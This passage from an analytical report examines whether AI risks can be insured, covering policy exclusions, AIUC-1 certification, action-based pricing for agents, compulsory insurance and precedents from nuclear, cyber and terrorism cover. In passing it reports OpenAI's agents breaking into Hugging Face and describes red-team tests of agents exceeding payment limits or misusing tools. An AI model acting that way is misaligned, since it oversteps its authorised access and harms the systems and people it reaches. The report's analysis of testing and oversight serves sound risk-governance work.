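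"Uninsurable" can also mean that cover costs more than clients will pay. In the shared-model example, the insurer would need about $6,440 per policy: $2,000 for expected claims, $1,000 for the original loading and $3,440 for the extra capital. A firm willing to pay only $5,000 would go uninsured. Better data wouldn't solve this, because the insurer and client might already agree about the risk. Cheaper capital or a change that made the shared failure rarer or smaller might.

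Finally, a loss may be too large for anyone to pay. No group of insurers could cover a disaster that destroyed much of the world economy, since it would also wipe out the investments they use to pay claims. Money also cannot compensate for the deaths of millions of people. A government can promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear, but its funds are limited too.

| Meaning | How to recognise it | What could change it |
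|---|---|---|
| No data yet | Insurers give widely different estimates of the same risk | Incident records, tests and time |
| Too costly | Insurers quote a price, but clients refuse it | Safer use, less correlation or cheaper capital |
| Beyond anyone's means | No insurer offers cover close to the worst possible loss at any price | Preventing the loss or limiting how much can depend on the system |

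These meanings call for different decisions about deployment. If the data is missing, a regulator could allow a small trial to produce it. If cover is too expensive, the deployer may be profiting while others bear a risk it won't pay to insure, though the price may also be high because the insurer knows too little about the risk. If the loss would be more than anyone could pay, insurance can't justify deployment, and the decision has to rest on evidence that the loss won't happen.

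The consultancy Privcore sorts generative AI harms in a similar way, by the number, size and correlation of claims. It expects that insurers can cover two of its four categories, and a third at a price that some organisations may be unable to afford. Only the last category, with many large and highly correlated claims, might fail Berliner's criteria.

A risk can do badly on the criteria and still be insured. Biener and colleagues studied 994 cyber losses and found that the losses were highly interrelated, data were lacking and information asymmetries were severe, much the same problems that generative AI has now. Yet American insurers were already collecting about $1.3 billion a year in cyber premiums, and the market was growing by 10 to 25 percent a year. But only about 6 percent of American companies had cover. When a risk violates a criterion, insurance may exist but stay scarce, expensive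 or narrow for years.

### The same system in different hands

A rule that an AI system "must be insurable" omits most of what determines insurability, starting with how the system is used. The same model can embarrass a company when it drafts advertising slogans and injure people when it gives medical advice. Jia and colleagues find that traditional AI, which makes predictions or sorts data within a narrow task, meets the criteria relatively well because its risks are easier to predict. A general-purpose model restricted to a narrow task might gain some of that advantage if its deployer enforces the restriction.

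Insurability also depends on the contract's payout limit. If the insurer of the 10,000 firms caps each payout at $20,000, a failure year costs it $46 million instead of $460 million. It can probably insure the risk with that cap, but a firm with a $200,000 claim would have to cover the other $180,000 itself. Almost any risk becomes insurable if the cap is low enough, so a policy's existence proves little unless its limit bears some relation to the possible harm.

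Insurability also differs between markets. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that data on AI incidents may be scarce outside the Western world and that demand for cover is still limited. An American insurer might therefore price cover for a system that a Japanese insurer would decline.

The risk also depends on what else an insurer has in its pool. If 100 insurers each covered 100 of the firms that share a model, a year in which the model failed would cost each insurer about $4.6 million, which a company that also insures houses, ships and factories could probably absorb. But insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. If all 100 had passed the risk to the same reinsurer, it would face the whole $460 million.

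## What insurers cover, exclude and charge for

Berliner's criteria suggest which AI losses insurers will find hard to cover, and insurers' policies show what they have decided to do about those losses. A low price or a refusal to insure may give a regulator some evidence of how safe an AI system is, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. But prices and refusals also depend on other factors, and so far few of them are based on claims data.

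A policy can explicitly insure AI losses, which is called affirmative cover, or exclude them. If it does neither, the insurer has a silent exposure, and a court may have to decide whether wording written before insurers considered AI applies to a loss.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* sorts the market into these categories, using a grid of 55 threats and 26 products (1,430 cells). Three people coded each cell independently, using AI models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion. A cell counts as affirmative if the insurer's public description names the threat or uses a broad phrase, such as "AI agent failure", that plausibly includes it. It counts as excluded if the published wording rules out the threat. It counts as silent if the only evidence is one press report.

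| Position | Cells | Share of all cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| None found | 969 | 67.8% | |

The study coded public statements, not contracts, so it treats the affirmative share as an upper bound. A web page that promises cover for false AI statements counts as affirmative even if the contract removes most of that cover. This method favours broadly marketed products. A policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has 44 affirmative cells, the most of any product. A more narrowly defined policy from the reinsurer Munich Re, on sale since 2018, has 12.

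The rules for counting exclusions are stricter. The table counts the main American exclusion form against only three threats, although a literal reading could include many more. Counting it against all 55 would raise the number of excluded cells from 91 to 143. Every cell also has the same weight, whether thousands of companies buy the product or only a few, so the table doesn't show what share of businesses or losses is covered.

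A map by the insurance broker Aon, which CSIS reproduces, looks much bleaker. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight standard types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, only 13 have cover, nine have limited cover, and 90 are excluded. Many of those exclusions are not gaps, because a policy for employment disputes was never meant to pay for a data breach, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Counting the risks that no policy covers would be more useful. The map also leaves out specialist AI products and predates the exclusions that took effect in January 2026.

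Insurers' cover doesn't closely follow recorded harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data, had seven affirmative cells and no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative cells. Incident records probably understate drift, since a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure it.

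### Exclusions in standard policies

Most American companies carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach to these policies a standard generative AI exclusion written by the Insurance Services Office. This office belongs to the data company Verisk and is unrelated to the ISO that publishes TS 8200.

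*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes three versions of the exclusion. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes only advertising injury, and the third concerns a company's products and completed work. By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents.

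By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states. Each filing record lets an insurer add the exclusion to its policies, but the insurer might add it to thousands of them or to none. CSIS reports that AIG had no current plans to use the exclusion it filed.

According to CSIS, the technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damages. More than 60 insurance groups had filed for exclusions by the summer. Most of the filings used Verisk's three templates, so they weren't 60 separate judgements about AI. The approval rate also doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, since state regulators mainly check that insurers stay solvent and treat customers fairly.

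W.R. Berkley's wording is broader than the templates. It bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

The exclusions continued to spread in the autumn. In October, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that brokers were urging businesses to check their cover. A month later, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through professional liability policies too. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk has been drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

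Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to tidy up a safety manual, and a visitor who follows the manual is later injured. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the company could argue that the chatbot only corrected the grammar.

Coverage is also uncertain under policies without an AI exclusion. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an AIUC study that found that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. That figure must be rough, because insurers collect little data on how clients use AI. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an example of the uncertainty. Most cyber policies require an unauthorised human or malicious code that a human deployed, so an attack by an agent acting alone may not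 qualify, as Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out.

Few claims so far have involved autonomous AI attacks. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) describes claims up to June 2026 at the cyber insurer Resilience, which treated such attacks as a warning sign, not a current source of losses. Resilience's clients are mostly medium-sized and large companies, and cyber claims wouldn't show losses from a misleading chatbot. But the exclusions clearly came before most of the losses they exclude.

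### How much cover a company can buy

Specialist insurers sell affirmative cover in fairly small amounts. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. Armilla, which sells AI policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, offers up to $25 million, and AIUC up to $50 million.

The best-known figure for the largest developers' insurance dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. CSIS was still using that figure in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times as large, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds.

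These ceilings show how much capital insurers are willing to risk on AI, and that amount can change even if the technology doesn't. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC-led study behind the 90 percent figure, argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, provided the industry shares incident data, standards and models of AI catastrophes. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law whom CSIS cites, argued in May that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", partly because insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

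For now, the new products do not fully replace the coverage that the exclusions remove. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed by the state where it is sold, fully replaced that coverage. Several specialist policies come from the surplus-lines market, where customers may have less protection if the insurer fails.

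A company can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that it funds to pay the company's losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. No outsider judges the risk when a captive issues a policy, so a regulator shouldn't treat the policy's price as evidence of that risk.

Many of the people describing the gap in cover would profit from filling it. AIUC sells AI insurance, and contributors to its study work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends licensing the kind of verification organisation that Fathom designed. Testudo, which also sells AI cover, compiled the widely quoted figure that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is based on a cumulative count of lawsuits, which cannot fall, and it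 doesn't measure payouts.

### What specialist insurers test

Munich Re's aiSure insures an AI system's performance. The seller of an AI tool guarantees its customers a certain accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. According to CSIS, the policy pays when performance falls below the agreed threshold. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* adds that the price rises with the volume of use and each guarantee has its own limit.

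Suppose a company sells a tool that reads mortgage documents and guarantees that it will misread no more than 2 percent of them. The insurer tests it on 10,000 documents with known answers and finds 150 errors, or 1.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.3 to 1.7 percent, so the error rate should stay within the guarantee if future documents resemble those in the test. If the tool misreads 3 percent of 100,000 documents the next year, it makes 1,000 more errors than the guarantee allows. At an agreed $40 per excess error, the policy pays $40,000.

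Here the test is closely linked to the loss because both use the same error rate. The insurer still has to predict how fast the tool will drift, and Munich Re doesn't publish the claims data that would show how accurate its predictions are. The guarantee also covers only what the parties agreed to measure. If the tool met its target but made most of its errors on documents from one ethnic group, the seller could face a discrimination lawsuit that the guarantee wouldn't cover.

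AIUC insures agents against a wider range of failures, including false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks. It requires clients to obtain a certificate under its own standard, AIUC-1. The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements on data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and catastrophic misuse. Some call for documents, such as a plan for handling harmful outputs. Others call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months by trying to make it produce harmful or invented answers, stray from its task, or use tools without permission.

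For example, a tester would check whether a refund agent can exceed its payment limit or open another customer's records. These tests are closer to the losses an insurer might pay for than a general benchmark score is. But some of the controls most relevant to stopping an agent are optional, so a certificate doesn't prove that someone can interrupt it. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board, lists real-time intervention and the flagging of high-risk outputs for human review among the optional requirements.

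According to the same document, accredited outside auditors assess the client's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also writes the standard and sells the insurance. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and that another member of the founding team, Rajiv Dattani, had been METR's chief operating officer.

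An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test strictly. AIUC may have less reason to do so. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* classes it as a managing general agent, a type of firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of other insurers, which normally bear most of the losses. A regulator relying on AIUC-1 should ask how much AIUC itself loses when a certified AI agent fails.

No published evidence yet shows that clients who do well on these tests make fewer claims. Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data", a substitute for a history of claims. To check the idea, an insurer would have to compare the later claims of clients with high and low scores. If 1 percent of high scorers and 2 percent of low scorers made a claim each year, the insurer would need about 2,300 clients in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically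 significant difference. Because AIUC insures only certified agents, it can't learn from its claims how uncertified ones would have done, even with more clients.

### Pricing an agent from its actions

An insurer could instead base the price on records of what an agent does. Xu, Dai and colleagues argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that the model's name is too little information to set a price, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. They price each "episode", meaning one customer's task and the agent's log of it, using the logged actions, the value of the assets exposed, the cost of a human review, and the policy's terms.

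Each action receives a score:

Action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution

Reach is how much the action could affect, and attribution is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, reading a file scores zero. In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes the format of a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check things and score 0. Editing the program scores 0.081, and changing the database scores

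0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The method then combines the average score with the worst one and converts the result into a probability of failure:

R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) = 0.221

A failure would cost $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The premium adds 5 percent to that figure, 30 percent of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases (which the paper puts at $18,327), and a $50 fee:

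Premium = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

Two of these steps look wrong. The paper's definition uses the average of the worst fifth of the actions, not the single worst. With ten actions, averaging the worst two lowers the probability of failure to 13 percent and the expected loss to about $3,800. The $18,327 average for the worst 5 percent of cases is also too low. If a failure costs $29,200 on average and happens in more than 5 percent of cases, the worst 5 percent are all failures and must average at least $29,200. Correcting both steps gives a premium of at least $12,800, so the published price looks reasonable mainly because the two errors roughly cancel.

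The first correction matters more for control. In the paper's example, the agent must stop before a hard-to-reverse action if the probability of failure exceeds 15 percent. At 22 percent, it has to stop before changing the database, and at 13 percent it can go ahead.

The evidence for the method mixes real and synthetic data.

| Data | What is real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 simulated episodes | Nothing; a program generated the customers, actions and losses | The average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one price per product to $569 |
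| 5,000 coding-agent logs | The actions | The risk score separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
| 1,000 coding-agent logs | The actions; fixed rules assigned the customers and dollar losses | Controls based on the log cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72% |
| 300 of those logs, reviewed by an expert | The actions | The expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged |

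The $569 figure is the least informative result. The simulator generated both the actions and the expected losses from the same hidden probability of failure, so the actions were bound to predict the losses well. The AUC of 0.637 on real logs is a much weaker signal. The expert review supports the claim that the labels are plausible but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, not the size of the dollar losses.

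The most useful finding, which doesn't depend on those exact amounts, is that better pricing alone left the worst losses unchanged, because a premium determines who pays for a deleted database but doesn't restore it. Losses fell only when the same risk signal could also stop the agent, or send its next action to a person, before the damage was done. On the 1,000 coding logs, stopping every action of a dangerous type reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases to $5,018 and required intervening in 25.7 percent of episodes. Intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review reduced that average to $3,069 and required intervening in 18.8 percent of episodes.

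By the paper's figures, the probability of failure in the database example rises from about 6 percent to 23 percent when the agent changes the database. This adds nearly $4,900 to the expected loss. A review costing $80, the paper's figure for a typical coding customer, would pay for itself if it prevented 2 percent of that increase.

Accurate pricing alone doesn't keep the insurer solvent. In the simulation, premiums usually covered claims and costs only when they included a large charge for the worst losses, and fewer customers bought cover at those prices. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because insurers have no comparable past episodes to use in pricing a general-purpose agent.

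The method also depends on accurate logs. When a lower score means a lower premium, clients have a reason to make risky actions look harmless, so insurers need independent records as much as auditors do.

### What a premium or refusal measures

A liability premium reflects what the policyholder may have to pay, which can differ greatly from the harm its AI system causes. Two systems could each have a 2 percent yearly chance of causing serious harm but carry different premiums because their policyholders would be liable for different amounts.

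| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $1 million | $5 million |
| Chance that the company has to pay for it | 90% | 5% |
| Expected harm per year | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected liability per year | $18,000 | $5,000 |

System B does five times as much harm, but an insurer could charge far less to cover it, perhaps because its victims are hard to identify or can't prove what caused their losses. A contract that caps a developer's liability also lowers the developer's premium without making the model any safer.

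Insurers also charge for what they don't know. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as saying that restricted access to the most capable models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The insurer AXA XL offers a generative AI extension to its cyber policy for companies that develop or run their own models, but not for those that use services such as ChatGPT. Someone else's chatbot is harder for an insurer to inspect than a model the customer built, though using one isn't obviously more dangerous than building one.

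An insurer may also exclude AI losses from one policy only because it wants to sell the cover in another. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, told CSIS's readers to expect a repeat of cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded the losses and then sold separate cover for them. Chubb filed for AI exclusions, but it is also one of the insurers in a Google Cloud programme that has included an AI endorsement since 2025.

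A regulator could find out what an insurance quote measures by changing one thing at a time. It could ask several insurers to quote for a system, give them a thorough audit report, and ask again. Since the system hasn't changed, any change in price reflects what the insurers learned from the report. The regulator could then remove the requirement that a human approve large payments and ask for a third quote. If that quote is no higher, the premium doesn't reflect the danger the approval step was meant to reduce.

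## Requiring insurance before deployment

A regulator may learn something about a system's risk by asking insurers for quotes. Making insurance compulsory is also meant to reduce that risk. The argument is that liability gives the developer an expected cost, an insurer turns that cost into a premium, and the developer makes its system safer to lower the premium. A law requiring insurance doesn't by itself ensure that any of these steps happens.

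| Step | Conditions | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Liability creates a cost | Victims can trace the harm, sue and win | A law or contract shields the developer |
| The insurer prices the cost | The insurer can tell safer developers from riskier ones, and the policy includes the harm | The insurer charges by company size alone, or excludes catastrophes |
| The developer reduces the risk | Safety work costs less than it saves | Lawyers lower the premium more cheaply than engineers do |

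In comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) wrote that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer would never have to pay for a harm, an insurer has nothing to charge for. A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would shield frontier developers from liability when people use their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or to cause $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Developers would have to meet safety requirements, but agreeing to follow the European Union's rules would satisfy them, according to the official summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

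Much of the case for compulsory AI cover comes from Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for the insurance start-up AIUC. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) argues that the second step can partly succeed even if insurers can't judge each developer's safeguards. A premium based on how widely a company deploys its models still makes rapid expansion more expensive. But a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so this pricing rewards only caution about growth.

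The third step can fail because a liability insurer saves money whenever a client avoids paying damages, whether or not anyone is safer. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may hide an investigation's findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in cyber insurance where lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from telling the client what had gone wrong. This reduced the legal risk, but the client learned less about how to prevent another attack.

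Trout's best historical example avoids this problem. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work without proof of fault. Insurers could then save less money through legal manoeuvres, so they sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery presumably accounts for some of that fall.

### A $10 billion firm and a $100 billion harm

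A company is "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the damages a court might award against it. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that risk.

Yearly benefit to society = 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

Yearly benefit to the developer = 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

The safeguard is worth two and a half times its cost, but the developer would lose $150 million a year by paying for it. Stricter liability wouldn't help, because the developer can't lose more than its total assets.

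Suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The developer could still lose its $10 billion, because the harm exceeds the cover.

| | No insurance | $20 billion of cover | $30 billion of cover | $20 billion, but the insurer can't observe the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving on the premium | None | $100 million | $150 million | None |
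| Yearly reduction in the company's own expected loss | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total benefit of the safeguard to the developer | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Most that victims could receive | $10 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |

With $20 billion of cover, the developer still has no financial reason to install the safeguard, because it breaks even only at $30 billion. Trout estimates that $20 billion is the most any company can buy from commercial insurers, usually by combining several policies. Even the largest policy would leave most of the victims' losses uncovered. Victims would probably recover less than the table shows, because a young AI company's value lies mainly in its software and staff, and both could be worth much less to the company after a disaster.

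Compulsory insurance can also create moral hazard over smaller accidents. An uninsured company worth $10 billion would have to pay for a $5 billion accident itself, so insuring it can weaken its incentive to prevent one.

Evidence from pollution insurance fits this pattern. Trout cites studies in which insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes led companies to take less care, while insurance for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

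Most of the largest developers are larger than the company in the example. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay a $20 billion claim, while several start-ups probably could not. His figures for the start-ups quickly became outdated, but his main argument doesn't depend on them. He thinks competition for market share, and the tendency of the most optimistic company to move fastest, distort developers' decisions more than their limited assets do.

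Safety research is another example. Suppose a new technique would cost $30 million a year to develop and would save each of four competing developers $10 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but one insurer covering all four would save $40 million. This benefit depends on a single insurer covering most of the industry, since an insurer with one client would save only $10 million.

### What the proposals would require

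Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. According to CSIS, he expects insurers' scrutiny to force developers to invest in the safety their work requires.

Trout (2024) gives this idea a legal structure in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Only the developers would be liable, their liability would be capped, and insurance would be compulsory.

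His 2025 paper also proposes terms for the insurance. He rejects requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover against all kinds of AI harm. He expects that insurers would then compete on price, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed, and learn about the risk only from claims. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to buy cover, of perhaps $2 billion or more each, for a short list of catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and developers couldn't insure themselves through a captive insurer. Trout did this research before he joined AIUC, which didn't fund it but could profit if governments accepted his argument.

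Weil proposes addressing uninsurable risk with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that revealed a danger too large for anyone to insure. For example, a fault might have a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a minor accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a separate $100 billion loss that nobody could pay.

Expected unpayable loss = $100 billion / 10,000 = $10 million a year

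Punitive damages per minor accident = $10 million / 0.1 = $100 million

The developer would pay while it still had money, and a risk that never appears in its accounts would become an expected cost. But the court would have to estimate both probabilities, and the rule would not cover a catastrophe that no minor accident preceded. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report whose abstract the Institute for Law & AI publishes, combines punitive damages for catastrophic, uninsurable risks with compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

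Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, would extend existing compulsory insurance schemes to cover AI rather than require all AI businesses to insure. The United Kingdom did this in 2018, when it brought self-driving cars into ordinary motor insurance. She expects strict liability to persuade most other businesses to buy insurance voluntarily. This approach suits crashes and other familiar accidents, which insurers already cover and price. It does less about harms that would bankrupt the developer, because a company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay.

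Bills that would require AI developers to buy insurance are hard to find. Recent American proposals have focused on liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let people bring federal product-liability claims against developers and deployers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill drafted by Tsalidis (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harms such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, which would help if one had enough money to pay. But the bill does not require insurance, so a lone developer worth $10 billion would still have too little reason to prevent a $100 billion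 harm.

### Nuclear power

Private insurers would not cover America's first commercial nuclear plants at a price the electricity companies could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this by dividing the cost of an accident into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | The insurer of the plant where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Every operator of a large reactor, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from about 95 reactors |
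| Anything above that | Nobody automatically, because liability stops here | Congress decides |

The liability cap is therefore about $15.5 billion, or a little over $16 billion with a surcharge for claims and legal costs. In 1957 the federal government promised $500 million, but the industry pool later replaced that money. The act now commits Congress only to decide how to compensate victims for damage above the cap, so CSIS's description of the government as standing behind both private layers is no longer quite true for large reactors.

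The pool gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. The primary insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for weak engineering. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings agree fairly well with the public regulator's. Serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, due partly to insurers and partly to the regulator, which can shut a plant down.

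The insurers also seem to have estimated the risk better than the government. Their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, according to a study published in 1981. A 1975 government report had put the figure at one in 20,000, and a later review of actual events found the insurers' estimate closer. Trout presents this as remarkable accuracy with very little data, but hindsight may have helped, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979. Insurers also add a margin for uncertainty, so a high premium doesn't prove that they understood the risk.

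According to CSIS, the main weakness of the comparison with AI is that reactors sit at known sites under one regulator and an accident at one plant causes a single, local loss, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. The industry pool would also be harder to copy. Trout and colleagues sketch a version with about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the charge per reactor. They would owe it just as investors were losing confidence in the whole industry.

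AI is easier to insure than a nuclear reactor in one respect. Trout points out that a tester can attack a live AI system cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody can do with a reactor.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has been a commercial success. American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in 2017, despite two large attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved office work into homes, but higher premiums restored the insurers' profits.

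Whether cyber insurance improved security is much less certain. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who make the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), have also studied the cyber market. According to CSIS's summary of their cyber research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and seldom enforced them. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

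Practice has since improved, and insurers now commonly require a second proof of identity at login. Some also scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats cyber insurance as an encouraging precedent because companies with poor security can lose their cover. This gives companies a motive to improve their security, but it doesn't show that fewer attacks succeed. On balance, insurers were able to price risk across a whole market long before they learned how to reduce it.

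The record of cyber insurance is only a partial guide to compulsory AI insurance. Companies generally choose whether to buy cyber cover, and most policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so insurers have had less reason to prevent the largest losses. The market also took about 20 years to mature, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. CSIS adds that a cyber loss usually stays within one organisation, while a fault in an AI model could spread. This is a difference of degree, because the NotPetya cyberattack also spread across many organisations.

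### Terrorism

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Banks often lend for a large building only if the owner has insurance, so construction projects stalled. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Britain had already set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after bombs in the City of London drove reinsurers from the market.

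Governments stepped in mainly to keep offices, airports and building sites open, rather than to make attacks less likely. The American scheme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover but doesn't require businesses to buy it. Under terms that Congress set in 2019, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a national total of $100 billion a year, and charges nothing in advance. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues consider the scheme a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has weakened incentives to take care.

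A similar subsidy would probably do more damage in AI than in terrorism insurance, because a developer decides how to train, test and release its model, while the owner of an office tower can do little about terrorism beyond guarding the building. Free public cover would reward a company for taking more risk even though that company is best placed to prevent the loss.

An AI scheme would also have to define which events trigger payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers went to court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's $1.4 billion claim. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A law that covered "catastrophic AI failures" would invite similar disputes unless it specified the kind of failure, the size of the loss and the official who decides.

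### When nobody will sell the cover

The highest limits on specialist AI policies are around $50 million, so a rule requiring $2 billion of cover would demand 40 times that amount. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects them to refuse limits much above $500 million. Even if they agreed to cover $20 billion at the same rate, the developer in the earlier example would owe $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, up to a fifth of the company's value.

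If no developer can get the required insurance, the requirement is a ban. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". A ban may still be right for a particular system, but a legislature should decide that openly. Otherwise, public access to the system will depend on how much capital insurers have that year.

If the state supplies the missing cover, the rule stops being a ban, but the insurance policy is no longer evidence that anyone with money at stake examined the system and accepted the risk. The state may also have other reasons for wanting AI systems insured. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance, to speed up adoption. Under such a scheme, a company could meet an insurance requirement without its system being strictly tested.

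| Response | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capped cover | Insurers risk their own money up to the cap | The insurer has no reason to price harm above the cap |
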